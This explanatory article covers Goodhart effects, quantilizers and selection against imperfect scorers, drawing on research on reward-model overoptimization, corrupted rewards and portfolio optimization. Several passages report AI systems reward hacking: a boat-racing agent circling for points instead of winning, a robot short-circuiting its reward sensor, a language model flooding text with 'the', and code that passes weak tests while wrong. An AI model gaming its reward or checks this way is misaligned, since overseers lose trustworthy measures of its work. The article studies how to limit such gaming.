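To get above a threshold of 10, a high-skill firm needs luck of more than 9 and a low-skill firm needs luck of more than 10. Under the bell curve, luck above 9 is about 15,000 times as common as luck above 10, so nearly every firm that passes is skilled. Under the Cauchy distribution it is only 11% more common, so skill makes little difference to which firms pass. Denrell and colleagues prove that the high-skill share returns to its starting point of 50% if, and only if, luck is *long-tailed*. This means that the ratio

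P(luck > t + 1) ÷ P(luck > t)

approaches one as t grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two related theorems that allow more than two levels of true value. Both concern the average true value of all options with an estimate of at least t. A quantilizer gets this average when q is the share of the base distribution at or above t. As t rises, q shrinks and the quantilizer optimizes harder.

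In the first theorem, the average true value of these top scorers falls back to the average of the whole base distribution. It has four conditions:

- The errors are independent of the true values.
- The true values have a finite average.
- The errors are *subexponential*: the chance that two independent errors add up to more than a high level approaches twice the chance that one of them exceeds it.
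- The true values have a lighter tail than the errors. For some p greater than one, tᵖ × P(true value > t) ÷ P(error > t) approaches zero.

In the second theorem, the average true value of the top scorers grows without limit. The errors must again be independent of the true values, and the true values must have a finite average and no upper limit. The errors must also have a tail light enough that P(error > t + 1) ÷ P(error > t) approaches zero as t grows. Bell-curve errors meet this condition.

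Exponential errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem, because the ratio stays constant. If true values follow a bell curve, such errors make the response curve level off, much as it did in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example.

Suppose an option's estimate, which is the sum of its true value and an error, is 20. If true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, the most likely explanation is a true value of 10 and an error of 10, because a single draw of 20 is far less likely than two draws of 10. If only the errors are heavy-tailed, a single error of about 20 is far more likely than a true value of 10 combined with an error of 10. The estimate is then almost entirely error, and the option's true value is probably ordinary. If true values have tails as heavy as the errors do, an extreme estimate may instead come from a truly exceptional option, and the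 first theorem no longer applies.

The theorems describe what happens in the limit, but true value can start to fall well before that. Kwa and colleagues simulated picking the highest estimate from up to 65,536 options. True values had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, which gave a correlation of about 0.89 between estimates and true values. With bell-curve errors, the true value of the chosen option kept rising as the number of options grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall after about 100 or 1,000 options in five of six cases, and much later in the sixth. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, picking the highest estimate never produced a significant gain in true value.

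If the options' errors are independent and come from the same distribution, an option with a higher true value is at least as likely to get the top score as one with a lower true value. So argmax does at least as well on average as a random pick, however heavy the tails are. Argmax can do worse than random only when the errors depend on the options' true values, as they do for the planner's ten bad options.

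### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a penalty on KL divergence can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A program can follow the base distribution almost all the time and very occasionally pick an option with an enormous error. This raises its average estimate a lot but barely increases its KL divergence.

Suppose errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution with a standard deviation of 1.73. A program picks an option with an error above one million once in every 100,000 choices and otherwise samples from the base distribution. Its average error is about 15, but its KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.0003. If errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an average error of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 37.5. If true values are light-tailed, such a small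 divergence means their average has hardly changed. A 10% quantilizer couldn't behave like this, because it can make an option at most ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, where errors above one million are extremely rare.

This shows that a KL penalty permits bad solutions, but a program may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence and the estimate are more likely to both grow in ordinary training, which may let true value grow too. They did produce the failure in one experiment, where they trained a small language model on a score that included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Although the training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5, the score passed one billion and the model's text filled up with "the". Limiting the size of the scores would have prevented this.

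### Errors that depend on the option

The independence assumption is important for the reassuring theorem as well as the alarming one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which every estimate is unbiased and every error is light-tailed, yet stronger selection doesn't produce ever better options. True values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all the others have perfect estimates. An estimate of 10 could come from an option that is really worth 10, but such options are so rare that it almost certainly comes from an ordinary option with a large error. The average true value of the top scorers approaches 1, however high the threshold. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but large bell-curve errors are rare enough that the top scorers are mostly options with true values near 1.)

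Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. The AI scorers they tested appear to have light tails, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing hard against similar scorers reduced true value. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that high-error outputs also tend to have features people dislike.

Errors can also differ in size between options when nobody knows which estimates are the rough ones. Suppose 1,000 options have true values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For 990 of them, the errors also have a standard deviation of one, but for the other ten it is 10. The response curve turns down sharply, even though none of the errors is heavy-tailed:

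| Estimate | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 1.00 | 1.48 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

An estimate of 4 probably comes from one of the 990 more accurate estimates, but an estimate of 7 is almost certainly one of the ten rough ones. Argmax picks a rough one about 98% of the time, and the average true value of its choice is only about 0.2. A 10% quantilizer gets about 1.2 and a 3% quantilizer about 1.4. Compared with argmax, the 10% quantilizer gives up about 12.7 in estimated value but gains about 1 in true value. If the planner knew which ten estimates were rough, shrinkage would solve the problem without a quantilizer.

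Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, apply similar reasoning to people and firms. They argue that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. In one of their models, early success makes later success more likely, as when a popular product attracts more buyers. The strength of this effect varies between settings, and the observer doesn't know how strong it is in each. An extreme success suggests that the effect was strong and that the result therefore depended heavily on early luck, so a more moderate success can be better evidence of skill.

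Denrell and Fang (2010) similarly show in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be a sign of a forecaster's poor judgment. Someone who often makes wild predictions has more chances to be right about a rare event than a careful forecaster who seldom makes them.

Some real data show the same kind of flattening. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2023 study of 49,000 Swedish men who took a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with later earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This suggests a very high salary is not much better evidence of cognitive ability than a fairly high one. But the study covers only men in one country, and an employer might care about skills the test doesn't measure.

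A curve that turns down may turn up again. In Denrell and Liu's *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, viewers' ratings of action and adventure films rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again among the biggest sellers. The proposed explanation is that studios invest heavily in some films and little in others. Middling sales are good for a film on few screens but poor for a film on many, and films at that level may mostly be weak ones with heavy studio backing. Denrell and Liu found no such dip for dramas, which open in far fewer theaters. Where there is a dip in the middle, avoiding the top sellers may mean getting worse films, so a downturn favors mild optimization only if argmax's choice is on the low part of the curve.

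Repeated measurement can prevent some of these problems. Denrell and colleagues simulated an industry of 50 firms in which new firms replaced the worst-performing 10% each period. When each firm kept the same Cauchy-distributed luck for life, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20. When luck changed every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even though the tails were just as heavy. Passing many separate tests is good evidence of skill, but a single very high score might come from one lucky draw. A planner who can score options several times with independent errors may therefore do better to choose an option with consistently good scores than one with a single extreme score.

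### Quantilizing with corrupt rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is an early analysis of when a quantilizer obtains more true value than a maximizer. It studies programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In some situations, or *states*, the reward is corrupt, meaning that the program observes a reward different from the true one. In one example, a robot gets the maximum reward by standing in a shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

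If the corruption is unrestricted, no program can reliably do well. For every possible world, there is another with the same observed rewards in which the good states are bad and the bad states are good. A program can't distinguish the two worlds, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other.

Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most k of the N states are corrupt. They also assume that the program can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for any level δ between 0 and 1, no more than a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Their quantilizer visits every state, then chooses one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ. (Unlike q, this δ is a reward threshold and not a fraction of the options.)

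At least (1 − δ)N states should pass the threshold. The chance of choosing a corrupt one is therefore at most k/((1 − δ)N), and any other choice gives a reward of at least δ. Since the highest possible reward is 1,

regret ≤ 1 − δ × [1 − k/((1 − δ)N)].

The right-hand side is smallest when δ = 1 − √(k/N), which gives

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and the regret is at most about 0.06. The planner's list of 10,000 options has the same share of bad ones, and using this threshold would give an average true value of 0.954, for a regret of about 0.05. The 0.06 limit is slightly higher because it values every good option at only 0.968, when many are worth more.

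The limit on regret rises quickly with corruption, to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are. But under the same assumptions, a program that maximizes observed reward and one that tries to infer the true reward can both have a regret close to 1.

Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing at random wouldn't help if the corrupt states were scattered at random. If the planner's ten bad options had estimates spread randomly between 0 and 1, argmax would pick one of them only about once in 1,000 times. The quantilizer has an advantage when corruption produces the high rewards that a maximizer selects. For example, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer might therefore have to give up only about 20% of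 the score to choose among many ways of winning.

They also tested the idea in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles gave 0.1. The comparison included two standard learning methods, *Q-learning* and *softmax*. Q-learning learns the value of each action and here took the action with the highest learned value, except for 10% random moves. Softmax picks actions at random but favors those with higher learned values. The table shows average observed and true rewards, in that order and separated by a slash, after one million steps. For the quantilizers, it also shows the standard deviation of the true reward over 100 runs.

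| Method | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.93 / 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.67 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.94 / 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.77 ± 0.32 |

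With four goal tiles, the quantilizer with a threshold of 0.8 obtained about 0.01 less observed reward than Q-learning but 0.76 more true reward. Softmax gave up far more observed reward and gained much less true reward. Another of the paper's examples also shows that the kind of randomness matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. Softmax chooses among actions, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while the quantilizer chooses between the two states and picks the good one half the time.

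The quantilizer's results varied a lot because it usually settled on one tile and stayed there, getting a true reward of either about 0.9 or nearly nothing. Running it only once would therefore be a considerable gamble. With one goal tile, all three thresholds admit only that tile and the corrupt tile, so an exact quantilizer should average 0.45 at each threshold, but the program got 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. The shortfall presumably comes from how the program learned or chose its tile. The theoretical limit doesn't apply to the grid because it assumes that high rewards are common, and in the grid they aren't.

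### Which Goodhart effects turn the curve down?

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the ways optimizing a measure can go wrong into four types. The previous section covered regressional Goodhart, which never makes the response curve turn down when true values and errors follow bell curves. The other three types, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart, can each make it turn down.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when very high scores come from conditions where the usual relationship between score and true value no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose a researcher tests fertilizer doses of up to 2 units and concludes that each unit adds one unit of crop. The true gain from a dose of x is x − x²/20, which is 1.8 at a dose of 2, so the model seems accurate. But the true gain peaks at a dose of 10 and falls to zero at 20. If the options are doses from 0 to 20, argmax picks 20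 because the model predicts the largest gain there.

A 10% quantilizer that draws evenly from those doses gains only 0.9 on average, less than the 3.3 from a random dose. If the base distribution is instead the doses farmers normally use, say 0 to 4, the quantilizer gains 3.1. Argmax over the same doses would gain 3.2, so in this case the benefit comes from restricting the choice to familiar doses, not from randomizing among them.

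The other cause of extremal Goodhart, a change in the underlying conditions, can make the curve steeper instead of turning it down. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. Small differences between their highest readings may then correspond to large differences in real wind speed, so settling for a slightly lower reading could give up more than the model predicts.

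*Causal Goodhart* occurs when acting on a measure changes its relationship with the goal. Students with high grades may know more, but a teacher who raises everyone's grades doesn't teach them anything. A response curve drawn from past grades would slope upward, but the curve for raising grades this way would be flat. The curve can also turn down, as when so many windmills are built in a windy area that they slow the wind.

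*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when other people with different goals respond to the measure. In a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. In a ranking, similar behavior would create options with high estimates and low true values, like the planner's ten bad ones. Adversaries can also adapt to a quantilizer. If they can add 500 more bad options to the planner's list, and the base distribution still gives every option the same chance, bad options will fill the top 4.5%. The quantilizer then gets nothing either, so it needs a base distribution that adversaries can't easily change.

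## What happens when AI outputs are chosen by an imperfect scorer?

Language models make it easy to look for a response curve that turns down, because researchers can generate thousands of outputs, score them all and compare the scores with those of a better judge. The usual scorer is a *reward model*, which developers train to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. For computer programs, the scorer may be a set of tests. The better judge, which stands in for true value, could be a larger reward model or, for a math problem, the known answer.

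The *modeled gain* of best-of-n is how much it raises the average score above that of ordinary outputs from the same language model. Its *true gain* is how much it raises the judge's average score. The modeled cost of stopping at a smaller n is the modeled gain given up, and the true cost is the true gain given up.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n picked as n grew.

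| n | Answer | Score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Stopping at n = 10 instead of 100 lowers the modeled value by 0.66 but raises the true value by 0.82. The judge is also imperfect, since it rates the pothole above the sponge.

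### How true value rises and falls

Results for a single question are erratic, so Gao and colleagues averaged over many. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the judge. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two outputs the judge would score higher.

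As n grew, the average score kept rising, while the judge's average rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the true gain:

true gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. The number α sets how fast true value rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to n = 60,000.

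The formula also gives the true gain lost by stopping early. If the peak is at d*, the true gain at any other d is a fraction 1 − (1 − d/d*)² of the highest true gain. The average score grew very roughly in proportion to d, so d also gives a rough estimate of the modeled gain. The next table assumes that the peak is at n = 1,000 and shows both gains as a percentage of their values at the peak.

| n | Modeled gain | True gain |
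|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 74% |
| 100 | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 118% | 97% |
| 60,000 | 130% | 91% |
| 1 million | 147% | 78% |

Someone who stops at n = 100 would therefore give up about 22% of the modeled gain but only 5% of the true gain. (The average score rose a little more slowly at high d than this assumes, so the modeled loss would be somewhat smaller.) Someone who takes ten times the best number of samples would lose only 3% of the true gain. Both true losses are small because the parabola is flat near its top and d grows slowly with n. Best-of-n would need about 50 billion samples to lose the whole gain.

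A better scorer allows more selection. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the scorer got larger, so the peak was higher and came at a larger n. More training data also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four times as many new comparisons improved a scorer substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to optimize against a scorer trained on a given number of comparisons.

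When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, true value peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the score and the judge's rating was also almost the same. The larger model gained less from selection because its ordinary outputs were already better.

Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. True value again rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same average score, but at that score the two methods had similar true values. Peak true value was slightly higher with reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty raised the average score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising true value. The penalty's effect on true value was much like that of stopping training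 early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

If true values and errors followed independent bell curves, true value would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the scorer's training data, the scorer may learn to favor length even when extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warn that the formula may fail for models that can.

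### Can true value turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues studied the shape of the curve mathematically. Let r(u) be the average true value of outputs that outscore a fraction u of the base distribution. This is the response curve with ranks in place of estimates. The average true value under best-of-n is then

∫ r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with u running from 0 to 1. According to their theorem, this average either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible shapes:

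- True value keeps improving.
- True value improves and then declines, which they call *reward hacking*.
- True value declines and then improves, which they call *reward grokking*.
- True value declines from the start.

The theorem is stated for any true value that is bounded and never negative, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The average true value rises to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.05 around n = 460 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 10,000. The conclusion does hold if the response curve changes direction at most once. Otherwise, someone who sees the average true value start to fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

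Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, illustrates reward hacking with a calculation that uses five made-up outputs and no language model. The best output is worth 0.9 and makes up 16% of the base distribution. Two rarer outputs have higher scores but are worth only 0.4 and 0.1.

| n | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
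| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True value peaks at n = 8. Stopping at n = 4 instead lowers modeled value by 0.13 and true value by 0.06. Stopping at n = 8 instead of n = 1,000 lowers modeled value by 0.22 but raises true value by 0.58.

In a second version, the scorer overrates the most common output, which makes up half the base distribution and is worth nothing. Even very mild selection then lowers true value, from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2, and the best choice is not to select at all.

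### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for choosing n. It needs a set of outputs with both scores and true values, and works as follows:

1. Convert the scores to ranks between 0 and 1.
2. Use the true values at each rank to calculate how the average true value changes as n increases.
3. Find the n at which the change is zero, and round it to a whole number.

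In the earlier example of the planner with ten bad options, this gives n = 31. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and adjusts λ, which controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. It searches for the λ at which, among the outputs the rule picks, a higher rank no longer goes with a higher true value.

HedgeTune doesn't need access to the language model, but it does need some true values, which the scorer was meant to replace. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a more expensive judge and then reusing the chosen setting. But the right setting depends on outputs with very high scores. With n = 1,000, best-of-n picks from the top 0.1% of outputs by score about 63% of the time, and a random set of 1,000 outputs would contain only about one of these. It would be cheaper to score many outputs and send mostly the top ones to the judge, keeping track of their original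 ranks.

If the curve can turn more than once, a point where its slope is zero may be a low point or a minor peak rather than its highest point. Calculating the curve over the available range of n would show which it is. The optimizer's curse also applies to HedgeTune, so its estimate of the true value at the chosen setting will tend to be slightly too high.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the procedure on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the scores equal to true value except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the tuned setting chose responses with about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n did, from around n = 50. At that point, ordinary best-of-n picks from the reversed group 92% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues built these errors in, so the result isn't evidence that real scorers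 have them.

A more realistic test used scorers with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger reward model. In some versions, the researchers reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. They applied the scorers to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Where true value rose and then fell, tuning either n or λ avoided the decline. Where a scorer's ratings conflicted with the judge's throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the scorer and picking a response at random.

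### Scorer accuracy and coverage

The best n depends on how accurate the scorer is and how often the language model produces good outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive limits on the loss from both causes. They measure the scorer's inaccuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error on the model's normal outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the scorer's average squared error on the chosen outputs is at most nε², and its average error is at most √n × ε. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the average error could reach 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100.

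A larger n also has a benefit, because the model is more likely to produce at least one good output. *Coverage* measures how many draws this takes. If the goal is a correct answer and the model gives one 5% of the time, the coverage number is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the goal by at most about

coverage ÷ n + √n × ε,

leaving out constants and a logarithm. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second increases, so the best n balances them. By this formula, a scorer that is eight times as accurate allows an n four times as large and makes the limit four times smaller.

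The limit on the best possible method would become eight times smaller. Huang and colleagues designed a rule called *inference-time pessimism* that achieves this. It drops every output whose score is below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.9, an output at 0.95 becomes ten times as likely as in the base distribution, and one at 1.0 becomes 20 times as likely. A 10% quantilizer would make both ten times as likely.

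With best-of-n, drawing more samples means stronger optimization. The pessimistic rule has a separate setting for optimization strength, so extra samples only make the program follow the rule more accurately. The rule's guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as n grows.

### Does true value always fall?

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-8,192 with the pessimistic rule on questions with known answers, so they could judge responses much more reliably than a reward model can. They generated about 20,000 responses per question. The next table shows results for one language model, Mistral-7B, on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH). Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers, so an increase from 40% to 60% correct would count as 50%.

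| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With OASST, the weakest scorer, best-of-8,192 was worse than not selecting at all. On GSM8K, accuracy with this scorer rose and then fell as n grew, while the average score kept rising. Stopping early would therefore have lowered the score but improved accuracy. With ARMO-RM, the pessimistic rule lost about a sixth of the gain on GSM8K. The difference on MATH was similar in size but much less certain, because the test had only 512 questions.

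The pattern was similar for other language models. Best-of-8,192 with OASST reduced accuracy in nine of 11 combinations of model and task, though some reductions were within the margin of error. With the other three scorers, it increased accuracy in all 33 cases. For some combinations, accuracy never declined as n grew, so the peak was at 8,192 or beyond. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues used whichever strength setting worked best.

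On one GSM8K problem, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-n selection would always pick a correct answer once n was large enough. ARMO-RM still scored some ordinary answers wrongly, but these mistakes did not affect the final choice. The response curve is highest at the top of the score range, so stopping early only increases the risk of missing the correct answers there.

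Averages over a whole task can hide such differences between questions. A single n for every question may be too high for some and too low for others. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt. All the scorers they tested have at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results where true value peaks with much larger scorers.

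### Tests that accept wrong answers

In many programming tasks, the scorer is a set of tests that a program either passes or fails. A language model writes programs until one passes or it has made n attempts. The tests may not cover everything, so some wrong programs pass.

Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If the model writes a correct program 20% of the time, then 83% of the programs that pass are correct (0.20 ÷ 0.24). If it writes a correct program 1% of the time, only 17% are. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't change these percentages. As attempts increase, the model's reported success rate therefore approaches 100%, while its true success rate approaches 83% or 17%.

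In this example, the true success rate levels off but doesn't fall. Further attempts can become harmful if a wrong program is worse than none. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and no program is worth 0. Half the tasks are easy, with a 20% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance.

| Attempts allowed (n) | Tasks with a passing program | Average true value |
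|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.06 |
| 7 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

The model solves most of the easy tasks within a few attempts. After that, most new passes come from hard tasks, where the programs are usually wrong. True value therefore peaks at n = 7, even though the tests are equally strict at every attempt. Better tests would move the peak. If the tests accepted only 0.5% of wrong programs, about two-thirds of the passing programs on hard tasks would be correct, and more attempts would always help.

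Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan study repeated sampling with imperfect tests in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). Huang and colleagues list it among the papers in which performance fell as the number of samples, n, increased.

### How extreme are the errors?

Heavy-tailed errors could also explain a decline. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two scorers, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters. They couldn't observe the errors directly, so they examined the scores. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, because heavy tails in true values and errors would rarely cancel.

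They gave both scorers 30,000 sequences of random text. The OpenAssistant model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, but Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then gave Starling 16,000 responses from a language model, Llama 7B-chat, and these scores looked light-tailed. The second test is more relevant because nobody uses random text as a base distribution.

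Random samples rarely include the most extreme outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found scored about 2.2, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A program that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 from Llama's normal behavior, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could draw about 1.7 million samples and raise the score much more. This is the opposite of the failure that Kwa and colleagues proved possible with heavy-tailed errors.

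These results cover only two scorers and a small part of possible text. A stronger search might find higher scores, and future scorers might have heavier tails. The errors may also depend on true value, in which case light tails give little protection. The small OpenAssistant scorer fits the description of OASST, the weakest scorer in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Its scores on random text showed no sign of heavy tails, yet choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers usually lowered accuracy.

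## How do modeled optima fare on new data in finance and engineering?

Investors and engineers also tend to pick whatever scores highest in a model. Researchers have compared these scores with later results for share portfolios, production plans, and designs such as proteins and materials. Only some of this research is evidence about mild optimization, because it often compares the top-scoring choice with one made by an entirely different rule.

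### Portfolios

*Mean-variance optimization*, which Markowitz introduced in 1952, divides an investor's money among assets by weighing average return against risk, measured by variance. The ideal amounts are

w = (1/γ) × Σ⁻¹μ,

where μ lists each asset's expected return above the safe interest rate, Σ is the table of variances and covariances, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. If μ and Σ are right, no portfolio has a higher *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation. In practice, investors have to estimate both from past returns.

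*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) shows how sensitive the result is to small errors. In its example, two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9% instead of 8%, the formula puts 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second. The negative amount means *short selling*, or selling borrowed assets in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

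Treating these returns as already measured above the safe rate, the Sharpe ratios are:

| | Optimized | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.128 (modeled cost) |
| True | 0.309 | 0.401 | −0.092 (true cost) |

Equal weights are the better choice, even though they appear to lower the Sharpe ratio by almost a quarter. The optimizer treats the one-point difference as real and takes on a lot of risk to exploit it. Michaud called mean-variance optimization an "error-maximiser" in 1989 for this reason. According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), a central finding since then is that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances.

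A portfolio's apparently excellent performance can be entirely noise. Suppose 25 assets all have an expected return equal to the safe rate, so that every portfolio has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. If returns are normally distributed, the portfolio that performs best over 120 months of data will have an apparent monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, compared with about 0.14 for the US stock market.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimizing models against the *1/N rule*, which puts the same amount into each of the N assets and uses no estimates. Several models included corrections for estimation error, such as shrinkage. For each month in seven sets of monthly returns, the researchers chose portfolios using only earlier returns, usually from the previous 120 months, and then recorded how the portfolios performed in the next month. No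 model was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, in the amount of trading required or in *certainty-equivalent return*, the safe return an investor would find equally attractive.

The 2006 draft shows how unstable the optimized portfolios were. The best portfolio of US industries, chosen with hindsight over the whole period, had weights between −322% and 145%. The weights chosen month by month ranged from about −3.8 million percent to 970,000 percent. Weights can get this large because the formula's long and short positions can nearly cancel, and scaling them to add up to 100% then makes both enormous.

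*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. The next table shows its monthly Sharpe ratios for plain mean-variance optimization, after trading costs. The modeled cost is the in-sample optimum's ratio minus the equal-weight ratio, and the true cost is measured as the optimizer's ratio on new data minus the equal-weight ratio.

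| Assets | In-sample optimum | Optimizer on new data | Equal weights | Modeled cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 S&P 500 sectors and market | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| 10 US industries and market | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| 9 international indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| US market and 2 factor portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
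| 20 groups of US stocks and market | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| The same 21 and 3 factor portfolios | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

A factor portfolio buys one kind of share and sells another short. The true cost was below the modeled cost in all six datasets and negative in four. Only two of the differences on new data were statistically significant: the optimizer did worse than equal weights with US industries and better in the last dataset. The better result depends on the measure, because the optimizer's certainty-equivalent return in that dataset was 0.34% a month, against 0.80% for equal weights. The in-sample figures use hindsight, so they aren't exactly what an investor would have expected at the time.

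### How much data would the optimizer need?

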